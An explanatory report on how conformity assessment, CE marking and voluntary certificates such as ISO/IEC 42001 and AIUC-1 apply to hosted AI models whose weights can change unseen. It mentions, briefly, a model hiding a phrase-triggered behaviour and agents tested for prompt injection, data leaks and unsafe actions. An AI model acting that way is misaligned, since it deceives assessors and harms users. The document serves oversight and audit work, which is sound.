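# Conformity assessment and certification labels for AI systems whose weights and updates cannot be inspected

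## How products are assessed, certified and marked

Conformity assessment shows, by testing, inspection or audit, that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It often results in a label (or mark), such as the CE letters on a phone charger. *Delivering supply chain confidence*, a brochure from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), cites an OECD figure that some 80% of trade involves testing, calibration, inspection or certification. Governments and private firms are now applying conformity assessment to AI systems. Most leading AI models run on computers that the company offering them controls. Users reach them over a network, outsiders seldom see their internals, and the company can change them at any time. Conformity assessment developed around physical goods, which mostly stay as they were when they left the factory, so an electric kettle is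 a useful first example.

### From requirement to label

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its definitions all start from a specified requirement, meaning a "need or expectation that is stated". Even a good product cannot conform if no requirement has been stated.

A company that wants to sell a kettle in the EU must comply with separate directives on electrical safety, electromagnetic interference and hazardous substances. These laws set broad goals, such as safety, that a laboratory cannot test directly. The company therefore usually uses harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the legal goals into requirements an engineer can measure. The European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request. Using them is generally voluntary,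 but a company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the product meets the parts of the law the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The Commission estimates that such standards take six years on average and expects its proposed reforms to cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Until a standard exists, a new kind of product may have no agreed test to pass. The reforms would also let companies rely on interim documents while a full standard is being prepared. The European Parliament and the Council must agree before any of this takes effect. Where the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can in some sectors write "common specifications" itself. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes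 a June 2026 political deal on two files that would extend this power. Under the deal, the Commission may act without first asking the standards organisations only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months.

Once the requirements are settled, someone selects the kettles to test. This step is called sampling, and a maker who does it can choose the best kettles. The next step is testing, which ISO/IEC define as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A laboratory might measure whether current leaks to the metal body, how hot the handle gets, and what happens when someone switches the kettle on empty. Inspection leaves more room for professional judgement, for instance on whether the warnings in the manual are clear enough. In an audit, assessors gather information and compare it with the requirements. They often audit factories and organisations,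 where there may be no single object to test.

After a kettle passes its tests, someone must review whether the samples and tests were suitable and sufficient for the requirements. The next step is to decide whether the kettle has been shown to meet those requirements. A negative decision may mean that the kettle is dangerous, or only that there was too little evidence. The 2020 edition of the standard added "decision" as a separate term from the review on which it is based.

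If the decision is positive, the responsible party issues a statement of conformity. The products and characteristics that the statement covers are its scope. A certificate for the electrical safety of one kettle model, for example, does not cover how fast the kettle boils, or any other model. ISO/IEC point out that the statement by itself is not a contractual or legal guarantee. The mark on the kettle shows buyers that a statement exists, but they have to find the document to learn its scope.

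The next step is surveillance, which in the ISO/IEC vocabulary means systematically repeating assessment activities so that the statement stays valid. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it if the kettle no longer meets the requirements. EU law uses "market surveillance" to mean the checks that public authorities make on goods already on sale. Both happen after the label is on the product, but different people carry them out, and a product can be subject to one without the other.

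### The maker's word and the independent test

Any of these steps can be done by the maker (the first party), by a buyer or someone else with an interest in using the product (the second party), or by someone independent who has no such interest (the third party). ISO/IEC still count a consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on the maker's behalf and under its control. Only a third party's statement of conformity may be called certification, while the maker's own is called a declaration.

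A manufacturer can put the CE marking on a kettle without an outside inspection. It assesses the product itself, compiles a technical file with drawings, a parts list and test reports, signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the marking, and keeps the papers for ten years in case an authority asks for them. According to *Questions and answers about the GS mark*, a guide from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), most CE-marked products reach the market this way, and the law requires a third party only for special products or in special cases.

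How much outside checking a product needs depends on the procedure its legislation prescribes. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's eight common "modules", lettered A to H, some with variants. Under module A, the maker does all the checking itself. Under module B, a notified body, which is an assessor that an EU member state has designated, examines the design. Under other modules, a notified body checks the factory's quality controls or the finished units. The CE marking can therefore appear both on a kettle that only its maker has tested and on a gas boiler that a notified body has examined. The EU's AI Act has also adopted the CE marking for high-risk AI systems.

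In Germany the kettle company can also apply for the GS mark, short for *geprüfte Sicherheit*, "tested safety". The mark is voluntary, and only an independent GS body can award it. The body examines a prototype against the German Product Safety Act, covering normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also confirms that the factory meets the conditions for making kettles that match the prototype. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose test bodies issue the mark, lists a first factory inspection before the award. Monitoring of production continues afterwards. The certificate lasts at most five years, or covers a specific quota or batch. The GS body publishes a list of the certificates it has issued, and it withdraws the maker's right to use the mark if the conditions are no longer met.

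BAuA's *GS Mark and Bodies* says the German GS mark offers "genuine confirmation of safety", in contrast to the CE marking. BAuA is a German federal institute praising a German mark, and it argues that compliance is more reliable because a neutral party has tested the product. It gives no figures on how often GS and CE products turn out to be dangerous. The argument is sound within that limit, but the advantage depends more on the procedure than on which mark a product carries. Where the law behind a CE marking already requires a design examination and outside checks on production, as for lifts and gas appliances, German law does not allow a GS mark as well, because it would add nothing.

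The GS mark also has a narrow scope. The GS body tests whether a kettle works only where safety depends on it, so the mark is not evidence of performance or durability. Some products are not eligible for the mark. Bicycle locks are excluded because buyers might take "tested safety" to mean that the lock's security had been tested, and clothes pegs are excluded because they pose too little danger to justify testing. The reason for excluding bicycle locks applies to any product whose buyers are likely to assume that a label covers more than the assessor examined.

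### Who checks the assessor

An independent test is only as reliable as the laboratory that ran it. Through accreditation, an authority examines the assessor and confirms that it is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation covers specific activities, so accreditation to test household appliances does not show that a laboratory can assess software.

Accreditation in the EU is a public task, and each member state that accredits assessors does so through a single national accreditation body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German body, describe these bodies as sovereign, non-profit public authorities. The assessors they supervise are mostly private and have contracts with the companies whose products they judge, an arrangement that scholars have criticised in the case of AI. GS bodies need separate permission from ZLS, the German states' central authority for safety engineering.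 To get it, they must be independent legal entities based in the EU or the European Free Trade Area, have no conflicts of interest, and have shown that they can do the specific work.

In practice, the chain of checks ends with peer assessment, in which accreditation bodies send people to examine one another. These assessors do not retest products such as kettles. Accreditation is a reason to trust a laboratory's methods and staff, but a competent laboratory can still reach the wrong result for a particular product.

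### Certifying a product, a process or an organisation

The word "certified" on a box does not show whether the assessor examined the product inside. In a type examination, the assessor tests one or a few specimens and certifies the design they represent. In batch certification, the certificate covers one identified lot. The ISO/IEC (2013) standard on product certification schemes explicitly allows both. A type certificate alone does not show that later units match the tested specimens. A kettle factory, for example, may have switched to a cheaper thermostat since the test. According to DGUV, a GS certificate differs from a type-test certificate under the EU's machinery directive in that the assessor must also monitor the factory.

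The assessor may instead have examined the production process. That certificate supports the belief that the 500,000th kettle matches the first. It doesn't show that the first kettle was any good, because a well-run factory can consistently reproduce a dangerous design.

The management system is further still from the product. It is the set of policies, responsibilities and records by which an organisation runs its affairs. The best-known requirements are in ISO 9001, on quality management. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a typical case, in which an independent body audits "Company A" and concludes that its quality management system fulfils ISO 9001. A customer can infer that Company A has a working procedure for things like handling complaints and correcting faults, but not that any particular Company A kettle is safe, because the auditor need not have tested one. Management certificates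 are still useful, since a company with no such procedures is unlikely to notice when its products go wrong, but it is easy to mistake this evidence about how a company works for evidence about its products.

### Why three kettles can vouch for a million

Suppose the laboratory tests three kettles drawn at random from a production run, and all three pass. If a share *p* of the run were faulty, the chance of drawing three good kettles would be (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 63%. On statistics alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, three passes are compatible with more than half the run being faulty. To show in the same way that no more than about one kettle in a thousand is faulty, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 without a failure, and some of the tests ruin the kettle.

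Testing a handful of kettles is accepted as grounds for marking a million because they all share a design. The temperature of the handle depends on the shape, the plastic and the heating element, which are the same in every unit, so a measurement on one is informative about the others. This reasoning holds if the design is fixed, production is controlled, and anyone can buy a unit and retest it.

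A fixed design means that the kettle in the shop has the same parts and layout as the kettle in the laboratory. EU guidance treats a product that someone has altered enough as a new product, with a new manufacturer responsible for it. Cooley's *The new blue* (2022), a law firm's summary of that guidance, lists three conditions: the change affects the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; it alters the hazard or raises the risk; and someone then supplies the product or, under some laws, puts it into service. The EU's framework focuses on when a product first goes on the market, which is starting to cause problems even for ordinary goods. Ashton reports that a Commission evaluation in 2022 found the framework poorly suited to repaired and recycled products, whose compliance may need checking again later.

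Controlled production means that the factory keeps making the design that passed. An outside body checks this for products with the GS mark, whereas buyers of a product with only a CE declaration rely on the manufacturer's own controls.

The possibility of retesting gives everyone else involved a reason to be honest. A competitor, a consumer magazine or a public authority can buy a kettle in a shop and have it tested in a laboratory without the maker's permission or knowledge. EU authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and the Commission itself calls market surveillance "insufficient", according to Ashton. In spring 2025, authorities examined imported toys and small electronic devices sold on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory testing put the share of dangerous products at 84%. Neither figure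 describes the market as a whole, because the authorities deliberately targeted goods with a high risk of breaking the rules. Still, toys and electrical goods generally need a CE marking to be sold in the EU, and authorities had to buy and test these products to find out whether the marking was reliable.

### What changes when the product is a hosted AI model

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of weights or more. Some companies publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model themselves. Most of the strongest models are instead hosted, meaning they run on computers that the provider (the company offering the system) or its contractor controls. Other software usually reaches a hosted model through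 an application programming interface (API), which carries inputs to the model and returns its outputs. Assessors often have only this API access.

The product includes more than the model's weights. Providers normally add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Changing one sentence of it can change what the model will and won't do, even if the weights stay the same. Providers may also quantise the weights, which means storing them at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory and costs less to run, but some of its answers may differ.

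A hash is a simple and reliable way to tell one version of a file from another. It is a short value computed from the file, which in practice changes whenever the file changes and does not reveal its contents. If an assessor records the hash of the weights on the day of the test, anyone who later holds the file can easily check whether it is the same one. With a hosted model, though, only the provider holds the file and can run this check. A hash of the weights also does not cover the system prompt, and a quantised copy has a different hash from the original even where the two behave almost alike.

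Hosting makes all three of the conditions that let tests on a few kettles count for a million harder to meet. The provider can change the design overnight by replacing the weights or the prompt. Controlling production means controlling which weights, precision and prompt are used to answer a given request, and this happens inside the provider's data centre. Anyone with an account can retest the model by sending it more questions, but nobody can take it to a laboratory and be sure it is the same version other customers get.

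A label on such a system therefore has to be backed by evidence on two questions. The quality question is whether the system that the assessor tested met the requirements. The identity question is whether the system now being served is the one that was tested, or an approved variation of it. For a kettle, a model number, a monitored factory and occasional checks on units bought from shops settle the identity question well enough that few buyers think to ask it. A hosted model needs separate evidence for each question. The provider can replace a model in April that an assessor tested thoroughly in March, and proof that the model has not changed since March is of little use if the tests were poor.

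## How the EU AI Act's conformity assessment works

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the system of declarations, certificates and CE markings to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Others are high-risk because they perform a safety function in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device.

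Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, according to the legal definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. These requirements cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not require conformity assessment for other AI systems.

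No provider has to go through the AI Act's conformity assessment yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Suppose a company sells a hosted tool that ranks job applications. Employment is one of the Annex III areas, and for every area except biometrics Article 43 prescribes internal control, which involves no notified body. Under Annex VI, the provider must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after launch match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.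 Of the common EU modules that Jacobs and colleagues describe, this procedure is closest to module A, under which a kettle maker does all the checking itself.

A provider can skip the conformity assessment if it concludes that its system, although it falls within an Annex III area, poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It must document that conclusion before launch and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept these duties. The company with the ranking tool cannot use this exemption, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants involves profiling them.

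Biometric systems have stricter rules. The category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone. A provider may choose between internal control and the notified-body procedure in Annex VII if it has applied harmonised standards to the Section 2 requirements or, where available, the Commission's substitute "common specifications". It must use a notified body if neither exists, or if it has applied the standards only in part or has not applied the specifications. Where the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body is mandatory only for the restricted part.

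Providers may normally choose any notified body. However, if a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

AI systems in regulated products follow the conformity assessment procedure for the product. If a gas boiler contains an AI system that cuts off the gas when the flame goes out, the notified body that examines the boiler also checks the AI system against the Section 2 requirements. This avoids two parallel assessments. The amended Article 43 adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system and applies the Annex VII rules on access to data and models. If a system falls under both a product law and an Annex III area, the product procedure applies.

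Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards in full. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or common specifications, covering all the Section 2 requirements. The amended article also provides that the presence of an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a third party. This is in tension with that condition, because a manufacturer cannot meet the condition while standards for the AI requirements are missing, and so must use an outside assessor.

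| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III areas other than biometrics, such as a tool ranking job applications | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with standards and specifications missing or not fully applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
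| Safety component of a regulated product, such as a boiler | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of this scheme and into a group of products, including aircraft and cars, whose AI requirements come through their sector's own legislation. The Commission must write those requirements into the machinery rules in time for August 2028.

### From application to certificate

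The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified-body procedure, in which the body audits the company and examines the system. A call-centre service that infers customers' emotions from their voices would go through it as follows.

The provider applies to a notified body for approval of its quality management system. The application lists every AI system the quality system covers and includes the technical documentation for each, along with the provider's procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting. The provider also declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most lenient decision. The notified body decides whether the quality system satisfies the Act and gives its reasons.

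The provider submits another application for the emotion-recognition service itself, with a technical file that describes the service, its version, how the provider developed and tested it, the data used, and the arrangements for human oversight. The notified body examines the file. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through an API or another remote connection.

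If the file leaves doubts, the body can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. A body that finds the provider's results convincing can therefore issue a certificate without sending the service any recordings, whereas a German GS body always examines a prototype. How reliable an Annex VII certificate is on quality depends heavily on how readily assessors find the provider's tests inadequate.

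If the AI system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", based mainly on its review of documents. The certificate gives the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the assessment, any conditions on its validity, and the data needed to identify the system. The certificate and its annexes must also contain the information needed to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control the system while it is in use.

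If the notified body refuses to issue a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining can cost far more than replacing a part, which is how a kettle maker would usually fix a faulty product.

The procedure's wording on identification data matters most for the identity question, but Annex VII does not specify what those data should be. A product name and version number would identify the service in the ordinary commercial sense, but the provider can keep both while changing the weights or the system prompt. A hash of the weights, with a record of the system prompt and numerical precision, would tie the certificate to one configuration. Under the Annex, a notified body can ask for these details but does not have to.

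The notified body continues to monitor the provider after issuing the certificate. The provider must let the body into the places where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and must share the information the body needs. The body audits the quality system periodically, though the Annex does not specify how often, and may run additional tests on certified systems during these audits. The provider must also report changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment. The stated purpose of this surveillance is to check that the provider follows its approved quality system, and any check of which model customers are actually getting is at most a by-product.

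### When an assessor may see the weights

Point 4.5 of Annex VII allows a notified body to examine the trained model and its parameters, which include the weights. The body must submit a reasoned request, and access must be necessary for assessing conformity. The body can get access only "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and have proved insufficient. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets also limits this access.

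In the call-centre example, an assessor might suspect that the service infers anger more readily from some accents than from others. It would first read the provider's test reports and check how many speakers of each accent are in the training data. It could then ask for new tests, or play matched recordings to the service and compare the results. These tests would probably be enough, and the assessor would have no grounds for seeing the weights. It would have stronger grounds if it suspected a concealed behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase, because nobody can test every phrase.

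Training data are easier for an assessor to get than weights. The assessor can have the data whenever they are relevant and necessary, without first trying other means of verification. This order makes some sense, because a leak of the weights could hand a competitor the whole product, and reading billions of numbers reveals little. But the rule is written for assessing the system's quality. To confirm later that a served model is the certified one, an assessor would want to record the hash of the weights on the day of the assessment. Point 4.5 gives it no routine opportunity to compute that hash, so it would have to accept a value supplied by the provider.

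The Annex also does not specify who must grant access when the provider does not have the model. Many AI products are built on a model that another company hosts, and their providers have never held the weights. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. In 2026 the European Union made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The agreement only has to cover what the provider needs to comply, so a supplier can argue that documents and API access are enough.

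A company that turns someone else's general chatbot into a high-risk system, for example by selling it as a recruitment tool, becomes the provider and must carry out the conformity assessment. The chatbot's original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion of high-risk uses may be enough to meet that condition.

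### How long certificates last and where the mark appears

According to Holistic AI's *Article 44*, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for systems in the Annex III areas. The provider can have it extended by up to the same period each time, after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

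A hosted model may change many times in the four years before its certificate expires. This limit applies only to certificates, and the recruitment tool has none because its provider did the assessment itself. The provider must keep its declaration up to date, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a self-declared mark can otherwise stay in place indefinitely.

Under Article 48, a system supplied digitally carries a digital CE marking, which users must be able to reach easily through the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. The recruitment tool might show the letters at the bottom of its start page. Where a physical mark is impossible or unsuitable, the marking can go on the packaging or in the accompanying documents.

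If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking. The number must also appear in advertising that says the system qualifies for the marking. The Commission assigns each body one number and has to keep a public, up-to-date list of the bodies and the activities they are notified for (DATUREX, *Art. 35 AI Act*). An informed buyer can therefore tell a self-assessed system from one that an outsider examined, but most people who see the marking on a screen are unlikely to know that a missing number indicates self-assessment.

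A digital CE mark is also less closely attached to the product than a stamped one. The mark on a web page does not change when the provider replaces the model behind the page.

### What the mark does not cover

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind popular chatbots, do not themselves undergo conformity assessment or get a CE marking under the Act. Instead, the Act requires their providers to prepare documentation and publish a summary of the models' training content, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks. The Commission supervises these duties.

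If a company builds a recruitment tool on a leading AI model, the CE marking applies to the tool for its stated purpose. The assessment has to take the model into account, because the tool's accuracy and robustness depend on it. However, the marking is not evidence that the same model is safe for giving medical advice or writing code, and the model's developer cannot use the marking for the model itself. The marking also does not apply to an ordinary chatbot that is not high-risk, even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

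European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Companies can instead use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to standards, but only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity.

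High-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates can also lawfully lack the mark. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The 2026 amendments explain this exemption in terms of individual units. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the date, it may keep selling others as long as the design remains unchanged. A hosted system has no units in that sense. Its provider can keep the exemption by claiming that the design is unchanged, and customers have little means of checking, so the identity question arises even for systems that no assessor has examined.

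### What changed in July 2026

These requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities would have made compliance so much more expensive that keeping those dates was not justified. The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers. It does not list Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until the requirements apply.

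The amendments also temporarily allow notified bodies that already work under product laws, such as those for medical devices, to assess AI systems in the products those laws cover. Their existing authorisation must have included checks on matters such as independence, impartiality and expertise, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

It is unclear how long the temporary power lasts under that transition. The article sets a deadline for applying, but under the recitals the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then end about six months before the requirements for AI in products begin to apply, and a body that applied late in the period could lack a designation when manufacturers needed it. The more practical reading is that a timely application is enough, but the text does not specify what happens while the application is pending.

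The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, responsible for the pre-market assessment of certain high-risk systems that need third-party assessment. These are systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

If the developer of the underlying model also provided the call-centre service, it would apply to the Commission. The Commission would assign the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and could withdraw the task immediately if the body performed it badly. The developer would still pay the body directly. The main difference from the ordinary procedure is that the provider no longer chooses its own assessor.

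Few systems are likely to take this path. The AI Office is responsible for systems that companies build on their own models, except for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border and financial institutions. Among the remaining systems, only biometric ones can need a notified body. If a model developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer and could investigate it, but the developer would still do its own assessment of the tool before launch.

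### Standards and assessors in late 2026

In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026, one harmonised standard existed and the rest were still in development.

That standard is EN 18286, which contains requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. Between those two steps, the Commission must check that a standard accurately reflects the law before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European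 Commission's *General FAQ*. Only that reference creates the presumption of conformity. If later standards also need three months for this step, those meant for December 2027 should be finished by the end of that summer.

Complying with EN 18286 does not allow providers of biometric systems to assess themselves. The standard covers quality management, which is a provider's duty under another part of the Act. The choice between internal control and a notified body depends on standards for the Section 2 requirements, such as data quality and accuracy. With the standards published so far, and without common specifications, the call-centre service would have to go to a notified body. EN 18286 is the only finished standard, and it is also the kind that deals least directly with the product, so a company can run its testing department exactly as it requires and still have no agreed figure for how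 often a recruitment tool may be wrong.

The recruitment tool's provider uses internal control whether or not standards exist. Without standards, it decides for itself what the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" means and whether the tool reaches that level, while a biometric provider has to convince an outside assessor.

Standards will supply much of the law's detail, so it matters who writes them. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant raised with the Commission in January 2025 the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee for AI standards. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

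The supply of assessors is also behind schedule. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but Germany's law for implementing the Act passed the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* (2026) by the TÜV association of testing companies. The Commission's public list gives the current number of designated bodies, which changes as member states notify new ones. The total can be misleading because each designation covers only particular types of system.

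The 2026 amendments introduced codes for this purpose, some describing the application and others the technology. A body assessing the call-centre service would need the code for emotion recognition and, if the service ran on a general-purpose model, probably also the one for generative AI. Experience with older image-classification systems would not be enough. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, come under a separate code for emerging technologies. The list could therefore include dozens of bodies but only one or two qualified to assess a particular product.

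To save time, assessors already designated under product law can use a single application and a combined assessment where the product law provides for one. The Commission's proposal for the amendments, published on the parliamentary exchange IPEX, also listed future guidelines on the competences and designation of assessors. Lowering the standards for assessors would be a poor way to gain capacity. DATUREX's *Recital 126* lists independence, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity among the conditions for notified bodies. Cybersecurity matters more if a body uses point 4.5, because it would then have access to some of its client's most valuable files.

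### Should providers assess themselves?

The AI Act relies on internal control for most Annex III systems partly because professional certifiers had little experience with them. Certifiers knew about electrical faults and failing brakes, but not about discrimination in recruitment or errors in deciding who gets public benefits. If every such system had needed a notified body from the first day, providers would have queued for a small number of assessors, many of whom were still learning the subject. Such a delay also protects established companies, whose existing systems can stay on the market while newcomers wait.

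Cost is another reason to let providers assess their own systems. A notified body charges for examining the quality system and the technical file, for periodic audits, and for a reassessment at least every four years. A large AI company could easily afford these fees, but most EU companies are small. Another argument for self-assessment, particularly strong for closed models, is that the provider has the weights, the training records and the logs of real use, so it can run tests that an outside assessor with API access cannot.

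But the best-informed party also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Kettle makers have the same conflict of interest, but a consumer magazine can buy a kettle, test it and publish the results. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool is not its customer, usually cannot run it on many other applications to check whether it treated them fairly, and may not know which tool the employer used. Because the people these systems can harm are poorly placed to catch a false declaration, that work falls to authorities whose checks on ordinary goods the Commission already calls insufficient.

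The shortage of assessors is a good reason to rely on internal control in 2027, but a weaker one later. Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other Annex III areas without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can object. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could start with recruitment or credit scoring, where a wrong decision is harmful and the person affected seldom sees how it was made. Evidence on how well internal control works has to come largely from inspections after launch, so too few inspections could make it look more effective than it is.

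An outside assessor would help more with judging a system's quality than with confirming that the model being served is the one that was tested. Under internal control, only the provider knows which model it tested and which one it serves. Under Annex VII, a notified body has reviewed the technical documentation and audits the provider periodically, but between audits it also relies on the provider to report changes.

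## Voluntary AI certificates and labels, and what each one vouches for

An ordinary customer-service chatbot doesn't need the EU's CE marking, but a business buying a chatbot still wants some assurance that it won't leak customer records or invent a refund policy. Several organisations now offer voluntary certificates and labels for this purpose. How useful a certificate is to the buyer depends mostly on what the assessor examined, which may be the supplier's procedures, a particular AI system, or how a hosted service ran over several months.

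Readers can't tell much from the assessor's name about what a certificate vouches for. BSI, the British standards body, tests the performance of language models, carries out EU conformity assessments of biometric systems and audits companies for an AI-agent certificate, among other services. A supplier that has paid for any one of these services can truthfully advertise a BSI assessment.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

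ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems. KPMG (2025), the accounting network whose Swiss firm certifies companies against the standard, lists the purposes of these management systems, including defining who is responsible for AI, assessing risks, managing data quality and monitoring AI systems throughout their life. Like ISO 9001, the standard deals with the organisation. It requires a company to have a process for assessing the risks of its chatbot, for example, but sets no limit on how often the chatbot may be wrong.

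The evidence consists mainly of documents, records and interviews. An auditor might ask for the chatbot's risk assessment, find out who approved it, and check what the company did after the last serious complaint.

ISO/IEC (2025) classify this work as third-party conformity assessment, so the result counts as certification in the strict sense. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules for certifiers' competence, consistency and reliability. ISO (2025) published the standard in July 2025, so the earliest certifiers worked under general rules for auditing management systems.

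Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate, covering four AI services, in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. One of the four is Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from many developers. The certificate is evidence that Amazon has working procedures for running Bedrock, but not evidence about the models themselves. Amazon can add or replace models between audits without affecting the certificate, as long as it follows its procedures.

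An assessor therefore cannot answer the quality question or the identity question directly from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate does make it more likely that the company keeps proper records of which version it is serving, and the assessor will need those records to answer the identity question.

Certifiers are still scarce in some places. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reports that the accreditation authority for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four bodies worldwide for this standard by September 2026. Authorities in other countries also accredit certifiers, so the global total is higher.

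### AIUC-1: one AI agent at a time

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures AI agents, runs a certification scheme for them called AIUC-1. These agents include assistants that can issue refunds or change bookings. The scheme's requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit under the scheme, describes the procedure in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company and AIUC first agree which agent is in scope. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. Next, it tests the agent with realistic hostile inputs, checking for invented answers, data leaks, unsafe actions and vulnerability to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent will read). Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides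 whether the agent and the company's controls conform. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

Sensiba, another audit firm, says that an AIUC-1 auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires neither, so AIUC-1 provides much better evidence about quality. But its oversight is weaker, because AIUC approves its own auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, whereas national accreditation bodies oversee ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

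The certificate lasts 12 months, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* adds that the agent must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the company must also test internally before deploying any change that needs formal approval. This requirement covers only the changes the company puts in that category. If the company updates its agent every week, about a dozen versions can reach customers between outside tests, checked only by the company itself.

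AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. This helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but certificates issued in January and October may refer to different requirements. Buyers should ask which edition the agent passed.

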